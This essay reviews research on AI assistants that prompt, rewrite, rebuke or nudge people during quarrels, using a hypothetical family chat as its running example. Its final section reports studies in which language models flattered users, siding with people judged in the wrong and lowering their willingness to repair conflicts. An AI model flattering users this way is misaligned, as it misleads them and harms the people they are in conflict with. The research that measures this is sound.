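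An asterisk marks ratings significantly higher than the baseline. The Basic Reminder did not differ significantly from the baseline on any measure. Chan and colleagues conclude that people need guidance on what to say as well as a signal to stop. They may be right, but a study of 31 people could easily miss a small benefit. The reminder's wording, "Verbal aggression detected", is also an accusation, and a friendlier prompt to pause might have worked better.

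Chan and colleagues' results don't establish their further claim that people need a warm tone to change how they think about a conflict, rather than how they word their messages. The Empathetic Guide did not score significantly higher than the Neutral Guide on any measure, and the two differed in the points and thumbs-up signs as well as in tone.

All of these outcomes are self-reported. The researchers did not count insults or have outsiders rate the conversations. Participants could see which mode they were using and had volunteered because they wanted to improve their relationships, so their ratings may partly reflect what they hoped for. Most of the 31 participants took part as couples, with both partners rating the same conversations, so the ratings were not all independent. One participant admitted to typing aggressive messages to see what the system would suggest.

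The interviews give some idea of how the prompts worked. One participant described wanting to send something very aggressive and losing the impulse when the pop-up appeared, apparently because it made them pause. Another had not thought of certain words as harsh until the assistant pointed out how they might feel to the partner. That person needed to know how the message might come across more than they needed time to calm down.

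Fourteen of the participants continued to a real-life phase, when they could open the app during any conflict over four weeks. The statistics come only from the simulated phase. For the real-life phase, Chan and colleagues rely on participants' own accounts, and participants were free to keep their most sensitive quarrels out of the app. Although 70% of participants ranked the Empathetic Guide the most effective mode, several said that in a serious argument they would probably ignore its longer messages, and that the Neutral Guide was more practical. Some also doubted that people in the middle of a fight would switch to a separate app. Ana's assistant has an advantage here because it is already in the chat she uses.

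### Suggested wording for strangers, and advice before a quarrel

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an older and much larger experiment. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans chatted online in pairs whose members disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 offered one person three alternative versions of their message at every other turn. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it or keep the original.

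Senders accepted two thirds of the suggestions, while Twitter users revised only 22% of the replies that triggered a prompt. One likely reason is that the suggestions were ready to send. Another is that they appeared whatever the tone of the message, so they didn't imply that the sender had done anything wrong. An assistant that offers wording this way avoids flagging messages by mistake, but it interrupts many people who need no help.

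The suggestions mainly benefited the recipients' conversation partners. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary conversations did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Recipients did not find their own conversations better. Both groups became more willing to respect political opponents in general. Among partners, this effect was about 2.5 points, rising to about 6 points when the recipient got all four planned suggestions, though only 44% of participants were in conversations that lasted that long.

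The suggestions did not shift participants' views on gun laws more than an ordinary conversation did, which is reassuring for a tool that rewrites political messages. But when Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they no longer found the other effects.

An assistant can also help before Ana writes anything, if she asks it what to do about her brother. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) turns Rosenberg's method into instructions for chatbots that advise people in a conflict. The chatbot should stick to observable facts and not guess at anyone's motives. It should acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing blame, and avoid dividing people into right and wrong. It should never encourage public shaming, and if important details are missing, it should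 ask about them before giving advice.

Sun and colleagues tested three small chatbots with three simulated users, and the instructions reduced escalation in all nine combinations. The reduction was modest. With one chatbot and the most stubborn user, for example, the share of conversations in which the user became more hostile fell from 64% to 56%. Language models played the users and other language models judged the outcomes, so it remains unknown whether real people would calm down.

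Neither SpeakSoftly nor this experiment measured the possible downsides of nonviolent communication. SpeakSoftly's definition of verbal aggression includes accusations, so the app would probably stop Ana from telling her brother that he should be ashamed of lying to their mother about money. The instructions from Sun and colleagues would discourage a chatbot from treating him as the one in the wrong. "I felt upset when I heard about the money" is gentler, but it hardly works as a sanction for lying. An assistant that always recommends this style protects civility but weakens other norms, such as honesty.

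### When to speak

Each of these systems follows a rule about when to intervene. Twitter used a threshold and a daily limit, Argyle and colleagues intervened every other turn, and SpeakSoftly responds to every message it classifies as aggressive. In a group chat, a good rule also has to account for the other people, who may be about to deal with the problem themselves.

In *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system chooses at each turn of a conversation whether to stay silent or send the group a short message. It looks for eight kinds of breakdown, including conflict, discussion that repeats without progress, a forgotten constraint and one person dominating. It should speak only if it finds one that the participants are not already repairing. It then picks a routine that suits the problem, such as asking a clarifying question or naming a trade-off. In Ana's family, the assistant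 would say nothing once her mother had written "That's enough, both of you".

The researchers tested this on 3,244 moments from software discussions, meetings and artificial conversations. Silence was the preferred choice in half of them. When simply asked for the next reply, GPT-5.4 spoke at every moment when silence was preferred. With ProACT, it spoke at 39% of them. That is a large improvement, but it would still be tiring to live with. In a family chat where 950 of 1,000 messages need no comment, the same rate would produce about 370 unnecessary interventions.

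The language model that scored the test rated the extra replies more leniently and found most of them acceptable. But it worked only from transcripts, and no real group received the replies. The conversations were also mostly about joint projects, where an unnecessary comment is less likely to hurt anyone than in a family quarrel. Yang and colleagues warn that in real use, a system that decides when to speak could steer a group or suppress dissent.

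Interventions can also make agreement harder. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) placed AI mediators in simulated negotiations between several parties. Language models played all the negotiators, with instructions to compete, avoid difficult topics or accommodate each other. The more sophisticated mediator watched for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, and spoke when the need seemed urgent enough. Another language model estimated how far the parties agreed at each point.

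Among competing negotiators, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with this mediator and by 6.8 points without one. Among negotiators who avoided difficult topics, agreement rose less with the mediator (13.3 points) than without one (17.5 points). Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. They also noticed that agreement often fell just after a skilful intervention, sometimes because the mediator had brought a hidden dispute into the open.

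Whether that is a failure depends on the people involved. A family that keeps the peace by never mentioning the loan may be better off with a silent assistant, or it may need to have the argument, and a score for agreement can't show which. Every negotiator was simulated, so the experiment also doesn't show how people who dread conflict would respond to a mediator who brings it up.

### Whose words are they?

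Suppose Ana accepts the suggested message, and her brother reads that she is worn out and would like him to drive their mother on Thursday. He might take the careful wording as a sign that she had calmed down and thought about how to put it. When AI writes or rewrites a message, the reader can't tell how much effort, attention and feeling the sender put into it. Chan and colleagues call this problem "empathy fog", a term they take from Wolfe and co-authors.

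The objection applies even if every word of the message is true. When Ana is angry, a gentle message from her is evidence of goodwill partly because it is hard to write. If anyone can produce one with a tap, her brother has less reason to trust such messages, including those she wrote without help. The experiment on gun laws raises the same worry. Partners felt better understood, but a sender who hadn't thought about the partner's point could still choose the version that restated it.

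Suggested wording can have drawbacks for senders too. A participant in the SpeakSoftly study worried that detailed suggestions could make couples "lose our own words, thoughts, and personality in communication".

SpeakSoftly's designers reply that their app leaves the work to the sender. It never sends a suggestion by itself, it has no button for replacing the draft with its suggestion, and senders can ignore its advice. Chan and colleagues report that participants generally rewrote their messages in their own words instead of copying the suggestions, and that doing so made them think about why the app had stopped the original. They compare the app to a wise friend. People often ask friends how to word a difficult message, and few would call the result insincere.

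This answer works well for the sender but less well for the reader. The pop-ups are private, so Ana's brother sees only the final message. He cannot know whether she struggled over the wording or typed out what the assistant proposed, and he cannot see the insult she held back. Before building SpeakSoftly, its designers interviewed a man who had tried to restrain himself in arguments but gave up because he felt wronged and got nothing in return. The app rewards such restraint with points, but his partner would not see those either.

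Ana's brother would learn more from a label such as "written with help". But if the assistant steps in only when someone is rude, the label would also reveal that her first draft was worse. It would reveal less if the assistant offered wording at regular intervals, as in the gun-law experiment. The family could also agree to use the assistant openly, so that everyone knows any message may have had help. The couples who tried SpeakSoftly were in this position, since both partners knew about the app. The designers' defence does not apply to tools that soften a message without asking the sender, as the speech assistant SADAS does with minor breaches, because the sender has made no effort to be kinder.

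Uncertainty about whether the wording is the sender's own probably matters more for some messages than others. When Ana asks her brother for a lift to the hospital, he mostly needs to know the day. But if she apologises for last week's insult, he wants to know whether she means it, and wording she may have borrowed is weaker evidence of that.

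## Rebukes, refusals and the standing to blame

Suppose Ana dismisses the prompt and the suggested wording, and her insult appears in the family chat. The assistant could then rebuke her by writing, "That was wrong. You owe your brother an apology." Ana can dismiss a prompt without disagreeing with anyone, but a rebuke is an accusation that she is expected to answer. She can apologise, explain herself or deny it, and her family may treat silence as an answer too. Designers of such an assistant have to decide how harsh its rebukes should be and whether Ana has any reason to answer to a machine.

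### How harsh a rebuke should be

Much of the research on harshness comes from roboticists at the Colorado School of Mines, who borrow the idea of "face" from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Face is the public image that people want to keep up, and it involves wanting both approval and freedom from interference. A rebuke in the family chat threatens both, because it makes Ana look bad and is an attempt to control what she does.

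Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, set out a deliberately simple model of how a robot could weigh this threat against the good a response might do. The value of a response A is the sum of its moral and social utility:

U(A) = U_moral(A) + U_social(A)

U_moral(A) = Σ ( |S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c| )

U_social(A) = − Σ I(O_i, v) × F(v, A)

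Both sums run over all observers, including the person who broke the norm. The variables are:

- S_a, the actual severity of the breach;
- S_i, how severe observer i thinks it is;
- S_c, the severity that the response conveys;
- I(O_i, v), how much the violator v cares about looking good to observer i;
- F(v, A), how strongly the response threatens the violator's face.

The moral part measures how much a response corrects people's views. It is each observer's error before the response minus the error that remains if they accept what the response conveys. Wen and Williams also suggest a penalty for dishonesty, β|S_a − S_c|, which could be larger for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide.

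Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10 and Ana, her brother and their mother are the only people in the chat. In the mild case, Ana calls her brother lazy. The severity is 2, and Ana rates it 0, her brother 4 and their mother 2. In the grave case, Ana tells the family about a debt her brother had mentioned to her in confidence. The severity is 8, and Ana rates it 1, her brother 9 and their mother 4. The assistant can ask "Are you sure you want to say that here?", which conveys a severity of 2 and has a face threat of 1, or say "That was wrong", which conveys a severity of 8 and has a face threat of 3. Ana cares equally about her image in all three people's eyes, including her own, so I is 1 throughout.

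| Breach | Response | Moral utility | Social utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Question | 4 − 0 = 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Mild | Rebuke | 4 − 18 = −14 | −9 | −23 |
| Grave | Question | 12 − 18 = −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Grave | Rebuke | 12 − 0 = 12 | −9 | 3 |

The model picks the gentle question for the mild breach and the rebuke for the grave one, as most people probably would. It also slightly favours rebuking Ana privately for the grave breach. With Ana as the only observer, the total is 7 − 3 = 4, although her mother still underestimates what Ana did.

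The model's recommendation is odd when a wrong is obvious. If all three already rated the betrayal 8, a rebuke would correct nobody and score −9, so under the model the assistant should say nothing. This is because the formula doesn't count an apology, a change in Ana's behaviour or her brother's relief that someone has defended him.

Wen and Williams themselves list several reasons why the model is too simple:

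- Observers differ. Correcting the violator may matter more than correcting bystanders, and a bystander who has done the same thing may feel embarrassed too.
- Victims may not want anyone to speak for them, because it can make them look incapable of defending themselves.
- Embarrassment does not grow in a straight line. Ten extra onlookers matter more when there were two to begin with than when there were 102.
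- Losing face can be good for people. A harsh response may be more memorable, and Confucian ethics values a sense of shame as part of moral growth. But a robot that gave this too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public.

They also assume that the robot already knows the right norms and how serious each breach actually is, and they leave open where this knowledge would come from. That is a large assumption, because the people who labelled the RENOVI conversations often disagreed about how serious a breach was. Wen and Williams also worry that robots that call out violations could become surveillance machines.

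### Robots that object, refuse or ask a question

In an earlier test of proportionality, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019, *Tact in Noncompliance*) showed 58 Americans videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replied with a pointed question about whether the student should be asking, or with a rebuke such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

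Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the hint and about right for the wallet. They thought the question was about right for the hint and too mild for the wallet, though the evidence for this last finding is weaker. Only the rebuke over the hint clearly made them like the robot less, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to choose the gentler response when in doubt.

The same experiment casts doubt on the moral half of Wen and Williams's formula. Which reply participants heard did not affect how serious they thought the request was or whether they thought Pepper could permissibly comply. If a stern reply does not change anyone's view of the breach, it causes a loss of face without correcting anything. However, Pepper expressed disapproval in both replies, and no version had it stay silent or agree, so objecting may still have done some good.

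A robot can also accidentally make a wrong seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, had another 58 people watch someone give Pepper an order in a laboratory with two computers. Half heard an order to inspect "the computer" and half an order to knock it over. In both cases Pepper asked which computer the person meant. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer before and after this exchange. The ratings rose more among those who heard the destructive order, by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

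The likely reason is that people normally ask "which one?" only if the answer matters to them. Pepper's question therefore suggested that it was willing to knock over at least one of the computers, even if it would have refused in the end. Robots of the time made this mistake because their software resolved ambiguities before checking whether an order was acceptable. But as Jackson and Williams concede, hearing a person give the order might have made it seem more acceptable, whatever the robot replied.

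Their next experiment, reported in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), addressed part of that doubt. Eighty people watched videos in which an office worker asked Pepper to steal "the cash box". Pepper either asked which of two boxes to steal or said that it could steal neither, because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible than those who saw the question did. The request alone can't explain this difference, since both groups heard it. But nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm, the question may have weakened it, or both.

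Jackson and Williams produced the refusal by changing the order of the steps. The robot now simulates every possible meaning of an order first, then asks only about those it could acceptably carry out. Ana's assistant would need a similar rule. If she asks for a crueller version of her insult and it replies, "Should it be about his job or his divorce?", it implies that cruelty is fine and she only has to choose the subject.

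These experiments suggest that people's sense of right and wrong depends more on whether a machine seems willing to go along than on how sternly it objects. A calm refusal might therefore have most of the benefits of a rebuke with fewer drawbacks. But the evidence is thin, because it consists of ratings people gave just after watching short videos.

In a later study, people made the bad requests themselves. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) had 31 people at their university play a worker whose colleague, Sam, has left the room. The worker asks a talking robot to hand over Sam's payment code, help cheat on a task, agree that Sam is incompetent or play a harmless prank. The robot answered each request in four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

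| Style | Part of the robot's reply | Appropriate | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "that is absolutely wrong" | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| Formal | "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.85 | 5.00 |
| Familiar and passive-aggressive | "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.62 | 4.12 |
| Vague | "What a thing to say." | 4.62 | 3.65 |

Participants thought the blunt reply came closest to matching the wrongness of the requests overall, and the others seemed too polite, which is not what the theory of face predicts. Mott and colleagues recommend that robots be blunt about breaches with material consequences, such as stealing a payment code, and formal about social ones. For the remark about Sam's competence, which is most like Ana's insult, people found the formal reply considerably more appropriate than the blunt one (5.68 against 4.45).

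Mott and colleagues suggest that people may dislike familiar language from a robot because the robot lacks the social standing to use it. That is possible, but they did not test the same replies from a human, and a passive-aggressive coworker might have scored just as badly.

### Talking to people who post toxic comments

Participants in the robot studies watched videos or played a role, but *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on people who had just posted something toxic on Reddit, a discussion site whose communities set and enforce their own rules. The seven participating communities had between 464,000 and 37 million members each and covered subjects from cute animals to Indian politics. The researchers invited people only if the community had removed one of their comments and a toxicity classifier had given that comment a high score.

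Between August 2023 and April 2024 the researchers invited 7,393 people, of whom 893 (12%) agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 340 to a control group, which had no conversation, and 553 to one of five chatbots. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, both now well out of date. Three discussed the removed comment. One explained what was wrong with it, one told stories to encourage empathy, and one cited the community's rules. Many people found these chatbots condescending, so the researchers replaced them with two that had a more casual tone. One asked what makes online conversations productive, and the other asked people about something they had done online that they were not proud of.

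| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the conversation | the removed comment | online behaviour in general |
| People who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Across both waves, 21% of conversations contained some hostility, and 21% of participants reflected on their own behaviour. Some reflected deeply, including one who described growing up with the idea that "if you're not pushing back, you're losing". Others justified themselves, often by saying the other person had deserved it, and a few of them later admitted they should have written something else. Hostile participants swore at the chatbot or tried to make it misbehave, but its replies stayed calm and many of them gave up.

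The second wave went better, but the softer approach may not be the only reason. The researchers did not randomly assign people to waves, and both the invitation and the chatbots changed. Because only 9% accepted the vaguer invitation, those who did may have been the people most willing to talk.

None of this led to a measurable change in behaviour. Foote and colleagues compared the four weeks before each removal with the four weeks after it. Relative to the control group, people assigned a chatbot showed no significant change in the average toxicity of their comments or the share that were toxic. They were also no less likely to have another comment removed or, in the second wave, to have Reddit suspend their account. No persuasive strategy worked better than the control, and neither did all the strategies combined.

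Foote and colleagues consider several explanations. Participants may have expressed regret because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, or they may have become kinder in ways that a toxicity score misses. The trial can't test either explanation. It offers some evidence against a third, that the chatbots made some people behave better and others worse, because neither reflective nor hostile conversations predicted a change in behaviour.

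Another possibility is that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, so they had little room to improve. People with a more toxic history were more likely to have hostile conversations, which supports this. Foote and colleagues also suggest that some participants sincerely wanted to change but failed to. Many already knew they were being toxic, so a rebuke would give them no new information. One said they enjoyed venting anger from behind a keyboard.

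The trial's design may also help explain the result. The group assigned to chatbots included people who never answered the opening question, and the typical conversation had only three messages from each side. People in the control group had also had a comment removed, so the trial measured what a conversation adds to that sanction. Twitter needed more than 200,000 users to measure a 6% drop in offensive replies, so a trial with 893 people would probably miss an effect of that size.

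Timing may matter as well. Twitter's prompt appeared while people were writing an offensive reply, whereas the Reddit chatbots talked to people afterwards. Someone who sincerely regrets a comment after talking to a chatbot may not think of that conversation when a stranger insults them a few days later.

### Do machines have standing to blame?

Several Reddit users objected to a bot telling them what to do. People who say "Who are you to tell me that?" may accept that they did wrong. What they deny is the speaker's standing, meaning the entitlement of a particular party to blame another for a wrong. The argument that machines lack it runs as follows:

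1. Blaming someone requires standing.
2. Standing requires membership in the moral community, a stake in the matter and freedom from hypocrisy.
3. An AI system has none of these.
4. Therefore an AI system lacks the standing to blame anyone.

The first premise is plausible if blaming includes a demand for an answer. Suppose Ana's uncle, who insults everyone, tells her that her message was cruel. He may be right, but she can reasonably refuse to explain herself to him. The premise is much less plausible if blaming only means judging that someone did wrong, because anyone can make a correct judgement.

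The moral community consists of those who can hold each other to account, so its members must also answer for themselves. In *Rage Against the Machine*, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams (2023) argues that machines cannot take part in moral relationships until they can reason with us and shape our shared norms. Williams thought that ChatGPT lacked the understanding, consistency and bodily experience this requires. Today's models can argue about norms at length, and if Leibo and colleagues are right, the models' judgements could change what people consider proper. Consistency and bodily experience are therefore the more serious obstacles.

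Accountability is another obstacle. If the assistant wrongly rebukes Ana, it can say it is sorry, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, give reasons to doubt that chatbots are the kind of agents that can apologise, rather than merely echo what people say when they are sorry. A similar doubt applies to blame, since a chatbot could produce the words of a rebuke without holding anyone to account. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that people offend their own dignity when they treat chatbots as equals. On that view, Ana might fail to respect herself if she apologised to the assistant, but she could still accept its criticism and apologise to her brother.

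Many people do not see robots as accountable. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, had people read about an assistant who advises a mine worker whether to sacrifice one miner to save four. Of the 370 who read about a robot assistant, 38.9% rejected the idea that a robot could be a proper target of blame. The researchers excluded these people, and the rest placed less moral trust in robot advisers than other participants placed in human ones (3.66 against 4.55 on a scale from 0 to 7). They considered the robots about as capable overall as human advisers, so people may trust a machine's competence and still doubt its moral authority.

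Altehenger and Menges (2024) defend blaming AI systems because it can serve many of the same purposes as blaming people. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that AI systems are entitled to blame us. Parents, for example, scold small children but don't accept being scolded by them until the children are much older.

The requirement that a critic have a personal stake is more plausible for mild breaches than for grave ones. A stranger shouldn't criticise Ana for being late to dinner with her brother, but any passer-by may object if she hits him. People can also gain standing from a role. A referee should have no stake in the match, and players accept the referee's decisions partly for that reason. A family could give an AI assistant a similar role, so its lack of a personal stake doesn't settle whether it has standing to blame.

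Hypocrisy is the weakest part of the argument, because an assistant has no brother to insult and so seems less hypocritical than any of Ana's relatives. But a chatbot that writes a cruel message for one user and rebukes another for sending one is inconsistent, and is open to much the same complaint as Ana's uncle. Ana might also complain that restraint is easy for something that never gets tired or angry. That isn't a charge of hypocrisy, but it may explain why a machine's rebuke seems unearned.

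If all three conditions are necessary, however, a machine that fails any one of them lacks the standing to blame. The case against machines is then mainly that it is doubtful whether they belong to the moral community, and defenders of AI rebukes have three main replies.

One possibility is that the assistant speaks for a community that does have standing. A receptionist who reads out the rules of a building needs no personal authority over visitors. In Mott and colleagues' study, the reply that participants rated most appropriate was the formal one, which spoke for the group in this way: "on this team, we don't ask such things". But the assistant can speak for a family only if the family has given it that task. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that AI is a tool built by people with interests of their own, often corporate ones. If the company that runs the chat wrote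 the rule, "we" may mean the company, and whether the company has the right to set that rule is a question of legitimacy.

A community's permission doesn't guarantee that people will listen, either. The Reddit chatbots had the moderators' approval, and one of them cited the community's rules, yet users often found such reminders condescending. The trial did not include human moderators having the same conversations, so some of these users might have reacted just as badly to a person.

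Another reply is that the assistant only reports a norm. "People in this family don't insult each other" is a claim about the family, and it needs evidence more than standing. But if the assistant says it just after Ana's insult, she will probably read it as a rebuke. Pepper's question about the computers shows how readily people find a moral message in a machine's literal words. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. If they do not really speak, the assistant isn't reporting anything, and if they do, someone or something has to answer for the report when it is wrong.

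The last reply is that standing does not matter if the criticism is true. Ana's brother is hurt whether or not the assistant has any right to mention it, and she has the same reason to apologise as if she had noticed it herself. This seems correct about her reasons, but it does not show that she owes the assistant an answer, because she owes that answer to her brother.

So the argument about standing counts against an assistant that demands an explanation or an apology on its own behalf, but much less against one that points out a harm and leaves the rest to the family. It barely affects refusals, because people can decline to take part in something without being entitled to blame those who do it. An assistant that won't write a crueller insult makes no demand of Ana. A refusal can still be wrong for other reasons, for instance if she needs help to get around an unjust rule.

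### Do people follow norms less when an AI is in the group?

People might feel less bound by a group's norms when one of its members is an AI if they see AI systems as outsiders to the moral community. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested this with a public goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. In each of ten rounds, three people and one computer-controlled player received 100 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player earned the most by keeping everything, but the group earned the most if everyone gave everything.

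Some groups read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In both cases it was a computer that gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Among the 236 participants, contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and declined to about 30 to 40 under both labels. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. People gave more when others had given more in the previous round. The label did not affect this pattern, participants' ratings of which contributions were socially appropriate, or their willingness to cooperate with one group member in a game afterwards.

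The result is less surprising given that players saw only the group's total, not what each person had given. Even the computer's strategy had no significant effect, so people apparently could hardly distinguish a player who gave everything from one who gave nothing. Mutzner and colleagues accept that the label might matter more if people could see what the AI did. They also cite an experiment by Makovi and co-authors in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

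The supposed AI never criticised or punished anyone, so the experiment shows that people can keep following a norm when an AI is present, but it doesn't test whether they would accept the AI enforcing it. Moreover, in a family chat everyone can see what the assistant says and to whom.

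## Moral improvement as an aim, and the risk of dependence

Prompts and rebukes respond to single messages, and Ana's assistant could send them for years without her becoming any kinder. A more ambitious designer might want to make her a better sister, so that she wants to send fewer insults. The risk is that she starts to rely on the assistant's judgement and lets her own weaken.

### Robots that nudge their owners towards justice

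Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges* (2016), ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners to treat other people more justly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world would be better if more people acted in ways that promote social justice.
2. Companion robots could influence how their owners behave, through speech, gestures, posture and touch.
3. Nudging people is sometimes justifiable, because they are forgetful, distracted and irrational.
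4. So it may be acceptable to build robots that nudge their owners towards justice.

Borenstein and Arkin take their account of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the same basic liberties and that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. A robot could smile when a child shares a toy, look disappointed when the child refuses, and encourage play with less familiar children. With adults, it could check its owner's calendar and suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign. It could also tap a parent who is working while a child sits alone in front of the television, though Borenstein and Arkin admit that the parent might feel accused of bad parenting.

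These examples don't depend much on Rawls. Almost any moral theory supports sharing toys, and a child who dislikes all inequality would reject some arrangements that Rawls allows. Borenstein and Arkin say they use Rawls mainly as an illustration. The choice of theory matters more when theories conflict, for instance over whether Ana should tell her brother a kind lie.

Borenstein and Arkin raise several objections themselves. Steering rational adults may fail to respect them, even with good motives. Someone could use the same techniques to sell people things they can't afford or to turn them against a minority. And some people will find it repugnant for a machine to work on their character. They answer the last objection by saying that a robot is less invasive than some biomedical methods of moral improvement, because its owner can switch it off. But moral improvement is meant to last, so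 if the nudges work, switching off the robot won't undo its influence.

The owner's degree of control also matters. Borenstein and Arkin describe robots that nudge only if the owner opts in, robots that nudge until the owner opts out, and robots whose nudges nobody can turn off. They see a possible case for the last kind if justice outweighs the owner's autonomy, but they don't endorse it.

In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin extend the proposal to empathy and charity. A robot might remind its owner of other people's suffering, express disapproval when the owner utters a slur, or make sad eyes when the owner decides not to donate. Arkin's laboratory had also designed rules for a robot to defuse tension between two people, a situation closer to Ana's quarrel.

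They expected robots to change people's moods or attitudes sooner than their characters, and warned that users might find a machine's show of empathy condescending. They also noted that people give to charity out of guilt or to save tax, not only out of empathy. This makes success hard to measure, because a sad-eyed robot could raise donations just by making its owner feel guilty.

### Training capacities instead of steering acts

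Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, likes the idea of robots that nudge but thinks Borenstein and Arkin chose the wrong target. It isn't clear why a robot should encourage charitable acts in particular, and empathy can make people favour those they easily identify with. If Ana feels strongly for her exhausted mother, for example, she may be harsher with her brother. Klincewicz would rather have robots train the capacities behind moral decisions, such as the ability to take another person's perspective, because these matter on most moral theories.

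The training consists of exercises from the Stoics, ancient philosophers who thought people could change their emotions by reasoning about them. Klincewicz sketches how a robot could prompt each exercise. The questions for Ana below are invented.

| Exercise | Purpose | A question for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing control | to waste less energy on what one cannot change | "Can you make him help, or only ask him?" |
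| Imagining a loss | to appreciate what one has without clinging to it | "What would you miss if you two stopped talking?" |
| Preparing for the day and reviewing it | to notice one's own conduct and stay calm about other people's | "How did you speak to your brother today?" |
| Staying in the present | to stop brooding over the past | "What do you need from him this week?" |
| Controlling emotions | to examine whether an emotion is reasonable | "What exactly are you angry about?" |

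A robot would need tact to do this well. The Stoic Epictetus advised people to remind themselves, when kissing their child, that the child is mortal. Klincewicz doubts that a robot would do any good by asking a happily married father to imagine his family dead.

The evidence that the exercises would work is indirect. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which draws on Stoic ideas, is effective against anxiety and depression, and this makes Klincewicz cautiously optimistic. But people can feel better without treating others better. Ana, for example, could become calm about her brother by ceasing to care about him.

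Klincewicz suggests measuring progress by how far a person's concern extends. The Stoic Hierocles pictured concern as a set of circles, running from oneself through parents and siblings to the whole human race. This measure suits a project against prejudice better than one about family quarrels, because Ana's brother is already in one of her inner circles. Klincewicz also observes that someone can care a great deal about social justice and find it hard to care about particular people. Such a person might do well on this measure and still treat relatives badly.

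Even so, the exercises have an advantage over a prompt that appears when Ana is about to press "send". She can do most of them when she isn't angry, and she does the thinking herself. If she gets into the habit of asking herself each evening how she treated people, she can continue without the robot.

### Flattery, and whether silence is neutral

Ana might prefer an assistant that doesn't judge her character, but that is harder to provide once she asks it for advice. Suppose she writes, "I called my brother a parasite and now he's sulking. How do I get him to help with Mum?" If the assistant replies with five tips for sharing care, she could easily take the reply to mean that the insult was acceptable.

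In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Leibo and colleagues make a similar point about companion chatbots that let extremist jokes pass. If saying nothing also influences people, the argument goes, designers can't avoid influencing them and should choose to do it well.

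The argument is sound but limited. It is strongest when someone has asked for advice, as Ana has here. Even if no option is perfectly neutral, some are much more intrusive than others.

Cheng and colleagues first found that 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. One set of test cases was 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The Decoder recounts one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". GPT-4o and several of the other models are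 now old, so current rates may differ.

Three experiments then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit community and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got flattering responses with those who got critical ones.

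| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's behaviour. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to these results. In letters to the other person, 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference.

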